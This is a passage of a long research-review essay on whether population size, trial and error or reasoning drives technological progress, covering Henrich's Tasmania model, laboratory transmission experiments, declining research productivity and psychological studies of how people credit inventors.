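| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a given skill, after leaving out children, old people and whichever sex did not practise it. In his model, a group that size would keep a skill of difficulty 7 and gradually lose one of difficulty 8. The model can therefore explain why Tasmanians kept improving their stone tools while losing other skills.

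Some archaeologists argued that Tasmanians gave up tools and fishing because these weren't worth the trouble in a harsh sea climate. Henrich answered by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, a colder place at the tip of South America. Its people hunted seals, as the Tasmanians did, but they also had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven different tools. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, and they had never entirely lost contact with the continent to the north.

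Henrich gave reasoning a small role in this model. He argued that after a few generations people will have made the improvements that ordinary experience and practical deduction suggest. The remaining improvements are hard to work out, so he expected most further progress to come from copying other people's lucky errors and occasional experiments. This is plausible for arrows, but it is an assumption of the model, not a result.

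### Counting fishing tools

Islands are good places to test the idea, because the sea limits how much people learn from their neighbours. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early contact with Europeans. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. In Ridley's examples from the study, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16.

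The larger populations had more tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool. This is a much weaker relationship than Kremer's proportional one, though counting tools doesn't measure the growth of technology. There were also exceptions, such as Tikopia, which had 1,500 people and 22 kinds of tool, while the Trobriand Islands had about 8,000 people and 19. Exactly how steeply the number of tools rises with population is uncertain, because there are only ten cases and one is more than 15 times as large as the next.

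The result has some support from farming and herding societies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) found that, across 40 of them, population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 percent of the variation in the number of parts. The risk of running out of food explained no significant additional variation.

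The pattern is different among hunter-gatherers. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study of early-contact groups in North America in which those facing more environmental risk had richer toolkits. When missing a seal could mean starvation, people have more reason to make a better harpoon. The anthropologist Dwight Read disputed the population explanation for Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012). A later paper, *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020), argued that Henrich's model works only if some people are implausibly skilled, and that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools support the risk explanation.

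### The challenge and the reply

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected almost every part of Henrich's argument. They wrote that bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that bone points are easy to make. One breaks a long bone and rubs the end on something rough. Long after they had given this up, Tasmanians still wove baskets and built waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are harder to make. (The two sides can't even agree about the canoes. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women swam alongside and pulled.)

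This is a serious problem for the Tasmanian example, since the model predicts that people lose the hardest skills first. Henrich had written that Tasmanians "likely lost, or never developed" most of the missing tools. He found both possibilities equally puzzling, but only in the first did a shrinking group forget what it knew.

Vaesen and colleagues also denied that people in small societies copy the best performer. Most studies find that children learn mainly from their parents, and if people learned only from a parent, population size would make no difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that people start with their parents and then switch if they see somebody do better. Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters. The reply seems right, because Henrich had shown in 2004 that the model works with very little such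 copying. If people copy the best performer only a fifth of the time, skills change a fifth as fast, but the threshold stays the same.

The disagreement about the data is harder to settle. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside another explanation, such as risk or how often a group moved. Only two supported an effect of population size, and both were of food producers. Henrich and colleagues replied that several of the other studies had measured the wrong population. The theory is about how many people share information, and a band of hunters that regularly meets its neighbours belongs to a group much larger than the band itself.

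That is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can count how many people shared information 10,000 years ago. A supporter can explain away a small group with many tools by supposing that it shared information with its neighbours. A related claim, that denser populations brought on the burst of new tools and art known as the Upper Palaeolithic, faces a similar difficulty. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates which suggest that Europe's population was at a historic low when the burst arrived there, although an earlier set of estimates had suggested the opposite.

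### Groups in the laboratory

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) assigned 366 male students to groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, which was more complicated, and then tried to draw one in 15 rounds. Larger groups lost less of what the videos had taught them, improved their tools more often, and more often kept both kinds of tool in use. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse.

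In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied how many people each participant could learn from. In one experiment, participants used an unfamiliar image-editing program to reproduce a complicated picture, then left instructions for the next generation. Some saw the work of one predecessor and others saw the work of five. After ten generations, the least skilled person with five predecessors was better than the most skilled person with one. In a second experiment, the first generation learned a set of climbing knots from an expert. Later generations got worse in both conditions, but more slowly when they had five people to learn from. In *United We Improve*, Yong (2013) reported the two teams' findings together as evidence that larger and more sociable groups are better at maintaining complex skills.

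Participants in both studies could see who had done well and ignore everyone else. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, removed that option. Their 543 students made paper planes after looking at all one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in chains where each student saw one plane and by 0.22 metres where each saw two, but fell by 0.23 metres where each saw four. Students who worked alone and made eight planes in a row improved by 1.38 metres.

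The students who saw four planes had better ones to copy, but they copied less accurately, probably because they had too much to remember. Fay and colleagues concluded that larger populations may help only under certain conditions. One such condition seems to be that learners can easily tell who is worth copying.

Too much contact can also do harm. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked students to invent a remedy for a virus by combining ingredients three at a time. Certain combinations produced a new ingredient, which made better combinations possible. The best remedies required discoveries from two separate lines of development. The 144 students (a figure from Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*) worked in groups of six, with 72 trials each. In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies.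 The other groups were split into three pairs, and from the 36th trial onwards a member of one pair occasionally visited another pair.

The fully connected groups did better at first. When somebody found a good ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two trials, so the whole group pursued one line and abandoned the other. On average they made their best remedy after only 35 trials. None of these groups completed both lines, whereas 58 percent of the partly connected groups did. All the groups were the same size and had the same number of trials, so the difference came from how varied their attempts were.

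Copying was effortless in the experiment, and Derex and Boyd point out that small, isolated groups would lose more of their skills outside the laboratory. The best arrangement is therefore probably somewhere between isolation and full connection. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* suggests that hunter-gatherer camps may come close to it, because they live apart but visit each other. The BaYaka of central Africa use 32 medicinal plants, and a study of them found nobody who knew them all.

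All these experiments compare groups with other groups. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) compares groups with individuals who had as much time as a whole group. Its 570 participants combined items to make new ones. Some worked in chains of four people for 25 minutes each, and some in groups of two or four. Others worked alone, either in one long session or in four 25-minute sessions on separate days. The people who worked alone on four separate days did best. They had no predecessor's results to decipher and nobody to duplicate their efforts.

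Four people do no better than one person who has four times as long, at least on a task that one person can learn in an afternoon. But a population can put 50 lifetimes of work into perfecting a canoe, far more than any individual could, even if it wastes much of that work.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

None of these experiments shows whether the people who improved a tool knew why it had improved. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested that in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. They gave French students a wheel with four spokes, each holding a weight that could slide in or out, and asked them to make it roll down a sloping one-metre track as fast as possible.

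Two principles determine the wheel's speed. A wheel speeds up more easily when its weights are near the hub, because this reduces its moment of inertia. Placing the weights unevenly can also help, because a wheel whose centre of mass is off to one side gets a better start. The fastest wheel is a compromise between the two, and few people would guess it.

The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, and then the next student saw the last two arrangements and how fast they had gone. Afterwards everyone took a test of how well they understood the wheels, in which they predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. Over the five generations the average speed rose from about 124 to about 146 metres an hour, close to the maximum of about 154, but test scores hardly changed.

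In a second version, students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on, but the wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories dealt with only one of the two principles. Students who inherited a theory about inertia understood inertia better and the centre of mass worse, and those who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the reverse. Both groups also tried a narrower range of arrangements. A partly correct theory can therefore do about as much harm as good, because it discourages people from trying things it predicts will fail.

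This is probably the best experimental evidence that technology can improve without understanding. In a 2024 review of the field, Derex and colleagues wrote that people need only copy successful solutions selectively. But the wheel is a favourable case for blind search. It had only four things to adjust, each trial gave a clear result within half a minute, and small changes usually had small effects. The students were also tuning a device that scientists had designed with a good knowledge of mechanics, not inventing one.

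François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) partly repeated the experiment and got a different result. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, they reported that people's understanding of the wheel grew as the wheel got faster. They concluded that people use what they see of others' work as material for their own reasoning about how things function. But the result doesn't show which improvement caused the other. Someone who inherits a fast wheel has a good example to learn from, which may have improved their understanding.

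Outside the laboratory, a craftsman has years to think about a tool. Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021), in *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, asked Hadza men in Tanzania, who make and hunt with their own bows, how different features of a bow affect the way it shoots. The men understood some of the mechanics well and others poorly. This counts against both the view that traditional craftsmen simply copy and the view that they worked out the whole design. Knowing part of how a bow works presumably helps a man choose wood or repair a fault, but the study can't show whether such knowledge guided the people who first developed the bow.

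An earlier experiment found a role for both. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015) reported that the ability to make informed guesses, and not just random changes, was important for producing innovations. Groups also made more complex objects than individuals who worked for the same length of time. (The 2024 experiment found the opposite for people who worked alone on separate days, so the answer seems to depend on the task and on how rested people are.)

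A recent theoretical paper, *Social Tinkering* (Chater and Christiansen, 2025), argues that human culture became complex largely because people kept adding ad hoc solutions to what they already had. That could well be true of languages and customs. The wheel experiments have made it more credible for technology, but the theory needs evidence about which solutions people reasoned their way to, and there is little such evidence for anything older than writing.

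### Eighteen times as many researchers

If more people produce proportionally faster progress, as in Kremer's simple model, modern technological progress should have sped up enormously. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That rate held fairly steady from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Each unit of effort in 2014 therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a unit did in 1971.

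Crop yields also grew at a fairly steady rate while the research devoted to them multiplied. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

Kremer had allowed for this possibility. He discussed a version of the model, proposed by Charles Jones, in which progress gets harder as technology advances:

growth rate of technology = *g* × *p* / *A*^(1 − φ)

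Here *A* is the level of technology. If φ is 1, the formula is the same as in the simple model, and 18 times as many researchers should make technology grow 18 times as fast. If φ is less than 1, the number of researchers has to keep growing to hold the growth rate steady. The figures for chips imply a φ of about 0.8, which means that each doubling of transistors took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. Over more than 21 doublings, this compounds to roughly an 18-fold increase.

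The formula can also be used to estimate what would have happened if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. By 2014, the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled about ten times instead of 21, making it about 1,100 times the 1971 number instead of about three million times. By this estimate, the growing number of researchers made a very large difference, even though each one seemed to achieve less and less.

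The finding therefore counts against the simplest view of scale, that twice the effort gives twice the rate of progress. But it still suggests that scale matters, and that progress would have slowed a great deal if effort had not grown.

The data don't show that the industry was short of clever people, even though 18 times the effort achieved only the same growth rate. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so an "extra researcher" may partly be a better microscope or a more expensive test chip. The extra people also did a great deal of thinking, so reasoning and experiments increased together, and we can't tell from the figures which was scarce.

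The 18-fold change is more likely to have come from harder problems than from less able researchers. The average recruit may have become somewhat less able as the industry hired more people, but ability would have had to collapse to explain a change that large. Doubling the transistors on an early chip meant adding a few thousand, while doubling them in 2014 meant adding billions, each only a few dozen atoms across in places. Perhaps a few people with a much better theory could have done this with less effort, but testing that would require comparing research teams with the same money and equipment that differed only in how well they reasoned.

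## What do experiments show about how people assign credit for achievements?

Nobody appears to have published a study that directly measures the supposed bias. Such a study would have to ask a large sample of people how much reasoning, scale and resources each contribute to new technology, and compare their answers with an independent estimate.

One obstacle is that there is no agreed estimate of how much reasoning contributed to an invention such as the light bulb. For other kinds of progress, researchers can sometimes compare people's estimates with official statistics. *Lay Theories of Moral Progress* mentions research in which people underestimated how far teenage pregnancies had fallen. For technology, researchers could still ask about things that are on record, such as how many tests BASF ran on its ammonia catalysts. If most people guessed far too low, say 50, that would be good evidence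 that they underrate trial and error.

*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a paper on cultural evolution, says that innovation "is often assumed to be the work of a talented few", but cites no survey for this. The closest thing to a measurement is a questionnaire that D'Errico and Yasseri (2026) gave to 843 US residents for *What they don't tell you about conspiracy theories*. It included a scale for "genius mentality", which they define in an article for general readers, *Why do some people who trust in science also believe in scientific conspiracy theories?* (2026), as the tendency to believe that exceptional individuals bring about progress by overturning the consensus through intuition. People who scored higher believed more conspiracy theories. This result helps show who holds the belief, but not whether the average person holds it too strongly. The scale also doesn't measure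 how much credit people give to reasoning, since intuition is nearly the opposite of working something out.

All the other evidence is indirect. Psychologists have studied how people judge quiz players, managers and job applicants, and it is uncertain how much each result applies to inventors.

### Forgetting the advantages

The attribution error is the tendency to explain an outcome by a person's traits and neglect the situation. *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes* (Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz, 1977) describes the best-known demonstration, a quiz played by pairs of students. The researchers randomly made one student in each pair the questioner and the other the contestant. The questioner wrote ten difficult general-knowledge questions, and the contestant got about four of them right. Observers then rated both students' general knowledge on a scale where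 50 was average, giving the questioners 82 and the contestants 49.

The questioners could choose subjects they knew about, so nobody saw the gaps in their knowledge. They were aware of this advantage and rated themselves and the contestants about equal. An inventor with a well-funded laboratory has a similar advantage, since the public sees the machine that worked but not what the inventor would have managed with fewer resources.

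Later studies weakened the result. According to Russell's master's thesis, *The Correspondence Bias* (1992), Sumpton and Gregson found that people rated the two students almost identically on subjects the quiz had not covered, and Davies found no bias when people knew beforehand that the experimenters had supplied the questions. In Russell's own experiment with 100 students, the bias disappeared when the experimenters supplied the questions and the contestant got six right instead of four. Observers seem able to allow for an advantage if it is obvious enough. Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, reproduced the effect in Australia but suggested that the contestants were just being modest. Modesty could explain why contestants rated themselves lower, but it can't easily explain the observers' ratings, because observers weren't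 rating themselves.

The quiz experiment also has no correct rating to compare people's ratings with. Random selection makes questioners and contestants equal on average, but a particular questioner may well know more than a particular contestant. Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Inflated Applicants* by telling people exactly how large the advantage was. They asked 23 admissions officers at a selective American university to judge nine imaginary graduates of colleges that were equally good but graded differently. The officers saw each candidate's grade average and their college's average. The table shows the percentage of candidates they admitted.

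| Average grade at the college | Candidate 0.3 below average | Candidate at average | Candidate 0.3 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (strict) | 0 | 9 | 26 |
| 3.0 | 4 | 57 | 87 |
| 3.6 (lenient) | 30 | 91 | 96 |

A below-average student from a lenient college had a slightly better chance of admission than an above-average student from a strict one. Overall, an extra grade point raised the chance of admission by about 97 percentage points if the candidate had earned it, and by about 50 if it came from the college's leniency. So admissions officers gave candidates roughly half as much credit for a college's lenient grading as for their own performance.

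Executives did better at a similar task. Swift and colleagues asked 129 of them to rate airport managers by the share of flights that left on time. At some airports 85 percent of flights normally did, and at others 70 percent did. Working at an easier airport raised a manager's rating by about half a point out of seven. Beating the airport's usual record by 5 percentage points, instead of falling short by 5, raised it by two and a half points. By the same rough arithmetic, the executives credited managers with about a seventh of the 15-point advantage that came from the airport. In real applications to four business schools, lenient grading also seemed to help applicants, though the size of the effect depended heavily on what else the analysis controlled for.

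These are the best experiments of this kind because the judges were experienced and had all the information they needed. People who read about an invention rarely have a figure comparable to the college's average grade. They would need to know how often other teams with the same budget succeeded, and usually nobody has worked that out.

### Some of it may be good judgement

Observers are sometimes right to infer ability from a success that the situation made easier. In the experiment that started this line of research, Jones and Harris (1967) showed students an essay for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that the writer had been assigned a side, they thought the writer partly believed it. According to *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995), this inference was much weaker than when the writer had been free to choose, but psychologists still treated it as a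 mistake.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argue that observers can correctly infer something about people's views from what they write under instruction, because instructions don't fully determine what people do. In one study, fewer than 70 percent of students told to write in favour of an unpopular policy did so. Those who obey are therefore a little more likely to agree with what they write.

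The same argument works for inventors. Suppose one engineer in ten is exceptional. In a rich laboratory, exceptional engineers succeed 80 percent of the time and ordinary ones 50 percent, so a success should raise the estimated chance that the engineer is exceptional from 10 percent to 15 percent. In a poor laboratory, exceptional engineers succeed 20 percent of the time and ordinary ones 2 percent, so a success should raise that estimate to 53 percent. Crediting the engineer is reasonable in both cases, but only a success in the poor laboratory justifies much confidence. This argument doesn't justify the choices of the admissions officers, who knew that the colleges were equally good and still preferred graduates of the lenient ones.

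People can also give the situation too much credit. Walker and colleagues discuss experiments by Quattrone in which people did this when they already knew what a writer believed and had to judge the pressure on the writer. Perhaps people overrate whatever they are asked about. If so, the usual question, "Who invented it?", would lead them to overrate the inventor, and a survey about laboratory budgets might lead them to overrate money.

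There is less support for a related hypothesis than for the attribution error itself. This hypothesis holds that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. Ross and colleagues took their quiz as support for it, but Malle (2006), in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution*, combined 173 studies and found almost no such difference overall.

Some evidence suggests that people favor internal explanations for natural phenomena as well as for other people. *Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted in early scientific explanation* reports that scientists' first explanations of a phenomenon have tended to rely on its internal properties, with context and relations added later. Seven experiments with 1,673 adults and children, and two with working scientists, tested for the same preference. This preference might explain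 why the journalists Patel described, who were new to AI, looked for one crucial person. But natural phenomena are very different from inventions, and nobody has tested whether people's explanations of a technology shift from internal properties to context as they learn about it.

### Leaders and teams

In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich argued that people overrate how much leaders affect their organisations. They found that when a company was doing well, a larger share of the Wall Street Journal's articles about it emphasised its leadership. They also gave students short descriptions of a company's results and asked what had caused those results. The students attributed the results more to the leader when they were extremely good or bad than when they were moderate.

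This result is worrying for the history of technology, which is mostly about major successes. If it carries over, people would give the inventor of a minor improvement a sensible share of the credit but give Edison or Watt too much. However, the students had no way of knowing the true share, and large effects may really be more likely to have an unusual cause. For company leaders, there are some independent estimates of the share. Lieberson and O'Connor (1972) compared 167 large companies over twenty years and attributed about 7 to 15 percent of the variation in their results to changes of leader, depending on the measure. Later estimates are generally higher, and economists still argue about how much of them is due to chance. Nobody has asked people to guess these percentages, so even here the bias is inferred.

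*There's No Team in I* (Kay, Proudfoot and Larrick, 2018) reports the experiments closest to technology. Participants saw a member of Apple's design team either alone or with his colleagues, and thought him more creative when he appeared alone. In another experiment, managers saw one member of a different team that had made a creative product. When that person appeared alone, the managers judged them as creative as someone who had supposedly done all the work without a team. So mentioning a team does little if people can't see it. Press photographs that show inventors alone could easily make them seem more creative in the same way.

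In a further experiment, people judged a member of an unsuccessful team less creative when that member was shown alone than when shown with the others. Kay and colleagues therefore found a preference for explaining outcomes by individuals more than a habit of flattering them. This finding also concerns only how people divide credit between one person and a team. Apple's other designers were reasoning too, so giving them their share of the credit would not give any to the company's factories or budget.

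Team members themselves have similar trouble seeing each other's work. Medical Xpress (2016) reported a study in which members of teams of eight or more claimed, between them, over 140 percent of the credit. In a team of eight, that means an average claim of 17.5 percent where an equal share would be 12.5. Part of the explanation is presumably that people remember what they did themselves and saw only some of what the others did. (Part of it may also be fair, if the members' contributions were complementary.)

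An experiment by Baranski and Muñoz-Herrera (2024) gives little support to the idea that the person who finishes an invention gets more credit than those who began it, as Edison did. Teams of three took turns at a building task with a time limit, while outsiders watched a video and chose which builder to hire. When a team failed, the outsiders were much less likely to hire the last builder. When it succeeded, they hired the first and the last equally often. This result may not apply to inventions, because the outsiders had watched everybody work and hardly anyone watches an invention from the beginning.

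### After the fact

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once known, as having been foreseeable. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people a passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to judge from it how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated a version of the experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect. They also replicated a later experiment in which people judged the results of scientific studies.

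For inventions, the more useful evidence comes from patent law. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, asked mock jurors whether an invention for teaching people to throw a baseball would have been obvious at the time. Among jurors who knew only the problem and what was already available, 24 percent thought a solution would have been obvious, compared with 76 percent of those who also knew the inventor's solution.

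Hindsight bias makes an invention look easier than it was, so it should reduce the credit people give the inventor. But it also hides the need for trial and error. Someone who knows that a mixed iron catalyst works for making ammonia may feel that a good chemist could have worked it out, and will then see BASF's 20,000 tests as a formality. So hindsight could lead people to overrate reasoning and underrate the inventor. Muthukrishna's complaint about lone geniuses and George3d6's complaint about "Reason" would then need different explanations.

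People also overrate how well they understand the devices they use. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood things like zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked and rated themselves again, this time lower. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, when people had to explain the plot of a film or a procedure such as baking biscuits. This is probably because people can see a zip's parts and mistake that for knowing how the parts work together.

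Psychologists have reproduced this drop many times, but a famous extension of it failed to replicate. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people became more politically moderate after trying to explain a policy. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried three times to repeat this result. Their participants became less sure that they understood the policies, but not more moderate.

Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, found that people also count other people's knowledge as their own. The researchers told participants about invented natural phenomena, such as a glowing rock, and said that scientists either had or had not explained them, without giving any explanation. People claimed to understand a phenomenon slightly better when told that scientists understood it. This difference disappeared when the scientists were said to be keeping the explanation secret,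 so people seem to be responding to knowledge they could get access to.

*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* connects this illusion with technology because the world is more complicated than we think. The connection is reasonable, since anyone who thinks a zip is a simple idea will see no need for the machines that stamp hundreds of identical teeth, or for the years engineers spent getting them to work. But the experiments measured what people think they know, not whom they credit. Someone who thinks zips are simple might also conclude that the inventor was nothing special.

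### Naming the unusual cause

In *Cause and Norm* (2009), the philosophers Hitchcock and Knobe argued that people know an event has many causes but single out the abnormal one, meaning whatever is rare, forbidden or not working as it should. People do this, they argued, because it is natural to imagine an abnormal thing being otherwise. For example, a warehouse fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but an investigator would name the spark as the cause because people easily imagine the warehouse without a spark and rarely imagine it without air.

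Philosophers call the choice of one cause among many "causal selection". If people favor rare causes over common ones when they explain inventions, they will credit the inventor's unusual mind and ignore the kind of laboratory that everyone in the field had.

In the standard experiment, people read about a university receptionist who keeps a supply of pens. Administrative staff may take them and professors may not, but both do. One morning a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist later has none left for an important message. Most people say the professor, not the assistant, caused the problem.

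The professor also broke a rule, so people may have been assigning blame, as Samland and Waldmann (2016) have argued. In *Causal Superseding* (2015), Kominsky and colleagues included a case with nobody to blame. A player wins if a coin lands heads and the total on two dice exceeds a certain number. Both happen. People were less inclined to say that the player won because of the coin when the dice had to total more than 11, which is much less likely than the total of more than 2 required in the other version. The coin landed heads in both.

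Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) turned the idea into a formula in *Normality and Actual Causal Strength*. When an outcome needed two factors, the causal score of one of them is

score = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *q*

Here *p* is how normal that factor is, which can be thought of as its probability, and *q* is how normal the other factor is. The first term represents imagining the factor absent, which people do more readily if it is rare, and seeing that the outcome would not have happened. The second represents imagining it present and checking whether it would have been enough to produce the outcome. For the coin, *p* is 0.5, so its score is 0.99 when the dice must beat 2 and 0.51 when they must beat 11, which matches the direction of the result.

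Suppose a discovery needs both a certain idea and a well-equipped laboratory. Of the chemists working on the problem, 1 percent would think of the idea and 90 percent have the laboratory. The idea's score is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.999, and the laboratory's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109. The table also shows what happens if the laboratory is the rare factor, and if either factor alone would have been enough. In that last case the formula reduces to *p*.

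| | Score of the idea | Score of the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed, idea rare | 0.999 | 0.109 |
| Both needed, laboratory rare | 0.109 | 0.999 |
| Either enough, idea rare | 0.01 | 0.90 |

In both of the first two rows, the discovery would have failed without the laboratory, so the difference in scores can't be due to how much the laboratory was needed. People who follow this rule should credit resources when resources stand out, and they probably do. For example, accounts of the Apollo programme usually mention its cost.

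The prediction in the last row is more surprising. If people believe that ordinary testing would have found the same thing anyway, they should give a rare idea less credit than the testing. Icard and colleagues found this reversal in experiments about everyday situations, not discoveries. It suggests that people might change their minds about inventors if they were told about the rivals who were close behind.

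It is often sensible to credit an achievement to whichever factor was rare. A university whose chemists all have good laboratories should look for better chemists, not more equipment, if it wants more discoveries. But which factor counts as rare depends on the comparison. Haber had unusual ideas and fairly usual equipment compared with other chemists in 1909, but a chemist in 1709 had nothing like his compressors, pure gases and electric heating. Biographies compare scientists with their contemporaries, so someone who reads many of them will repeatedly learn that the mind made the difference. Those comparisons don't show whether better minds are also what changed between 1709 and 1909, though a reader could easily conclude that they are.

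Causal selection is probably the most promising explanation of the bias, since it can explain why people leave the laboratory out of their explanations even when they know all about it.

### Effort, luck and circumstances

The metaphor used to describe an idea can also change how exceptional it seems. Elmore and Luna-Lucero (2017), in *Light Bulbs or Seeds?*, had people read about Alan Turing's work on the computer. In one version the idea came to him like a light bulb switching on, and in another it grew like a seed. Readers of the light-bulb version thought the idea was more exceptional. The light-bulb metaphor fits a common belief that ideas arrive in a sudden "Aha!" moment, which *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* calls the "myth of inspiration".

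But when Elmore and Luna-Lucero varied the inventor's sex, the light bulb metaphor raised people's opinion of men's genius, while the seed metaphor was better for their opinion of women's. Readers may have found each metaphor more convincing when it fitted a stereotype. The experiments show that a single phrase can change how much credit people give an inventor, but they compared sudden insight with slow growth, and neither version included anything about money or equipment.

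People can say they value effort over talent but judge performers the other way. In *Naturals and Strivers*, Tsay and Banaji (2011) played musicians two recordings and described one pianist as naturally gifted and the other as a hard worker. The musicians had said that effort mattered more, yet they rated the pianist described as gifted higher, even though both recordings were of the same person. A survey that asked people to divide the credit for an invention might therefore get polite answers that don't match how they judge real inventions.

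A preference for great talent also may not be specifically Western, though critics of individualism tend to suppose it is. *Does Creativity Have a Genius Bias?* reports tests on 812 people in India, China and the United States. The Indian and Chinese participants were more likely than the Americans to prefer genius-level creative work. However, the works were paintings, and people can prefer a masterpiece without having a theory of what produced it.

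Credit is also partly a reward. *Intuitive credit attribution and the priority rule* (2025) reports three British experiments about disputes between scientists. People gave a discoverer less credit, and thought the discoverer less competent, if that person could have copied the idea from someone else. The researchers suggest that people consider how competent a discoverer seems, how grateful they feel and who was first. Competence and gratitude don't apply to laboratories or budgets, so people who leave these out when sharing credit may still know that they mattered.

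Sometimes people put success down to luck. *Ability or luck* (Hamilton and Lordan, 2023) reviewed 16 papers on how people explain other people's success. In one, 136 white male managers put white managers' success down mainly to ability and effort, and black managers' success down to luck and easy jobs. The results for women were mixed. Several studies found no difference in how often people credited luck for men's and women's success, and in another, 114 female managers thought successful men had been luckier and had easier tasks than successful women. Observers evidently can explain success by circumstances, and some do so more readily for people they did not expect to succeed. If they judge inventors the same way, they could give different explanations for two people who make the same discovery with the same equipment.

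Sometimes most people explain success by circumstances. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 65 percent of Americans said that people are rich mainly because they had more advantages than others, and 33 percent said it was because they had worked harder. Respondents couldn't choose intelligence as an answer, and the question was about rich people in general. They might explain a famous inventor's fortune differently, which a survey could easily test.

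## Which incentives and selection effects could favour explanations by reasoning?

In the experiments on credit, psychologists chose what each participant saw, but outside the laboratory people mostly learn about inventions from inventors, researchers and historians, who may have reasons to describe the reasoning and leave out other causes. Critics have proposed several such reasons, usually in a sentence or two and without evidence, so most of the evidence comes from studies done for other purposes.

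### People who are good at thinking

A common suggestion is that clever people overrate cleverness because it is what they have. Goodreads' *The Fatal Conceit Quotes* includes an early version from the economist Friedrich Hayek's last book (1988): "intelligent people will tend to overvalue intelligence". According to the encyclopedia entry *The Fatal Conceit*, the historian Bruce Caldwell thinks Hayek's editor may have written the book. Kevin Kelly (2017) calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism", and says many who hold it are "guys who like to think".

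George3d6 added that schools teach people to see thinking as the only thing that drives the world. This is plausible because exams give every student the same questions and no materials, and examiners choose problems that thought alone can solve. After sixteen years of education, a graduate has faced thousands of such problems and hardly any that required waiting a month for a shipment of metal. But nobody seems to have tested whether graduates credit reasoning more than, say, apprentices do.

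Psychologists have tested whether people flatter themselves when they explain success. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, had 32 students read about Beth, a successful therapist who was tall, the youngest in her family and a leader of student groups. The students rated how much each trait had helped her. Half expected to play a therapist in front of others, and the rest expected to watch. Only those who expected to play the part gave more weight to traits they shared with Beth. In another experiment, students who had just failed an intellectual test gave more self-serving accounts of what makes a marriage succeed than students who had done well.

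These experiments are small, but they assigned people to groups at random, so they are decent evidence that wanting to look good can distort someone's theory of success. They don't show that clever people are especially prone to this, though. In earlier research that Dunning and colleagues describe, ambitious people thought ambition mattered more for leadership, and friendly people thought the same of friendliness. By the same logic, an experimenter would overrate experiments and an investor would overrate money.

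Books about progress could favour explanations by reasoning if the people who write them are mostly thinkers. The essayist Nassim Taleb has complained about this: "Practitioners don't write; they do." Newcomen and Calley left no record of how many engines they built before one worked, whereas Carnot published his theory of engines as a book.

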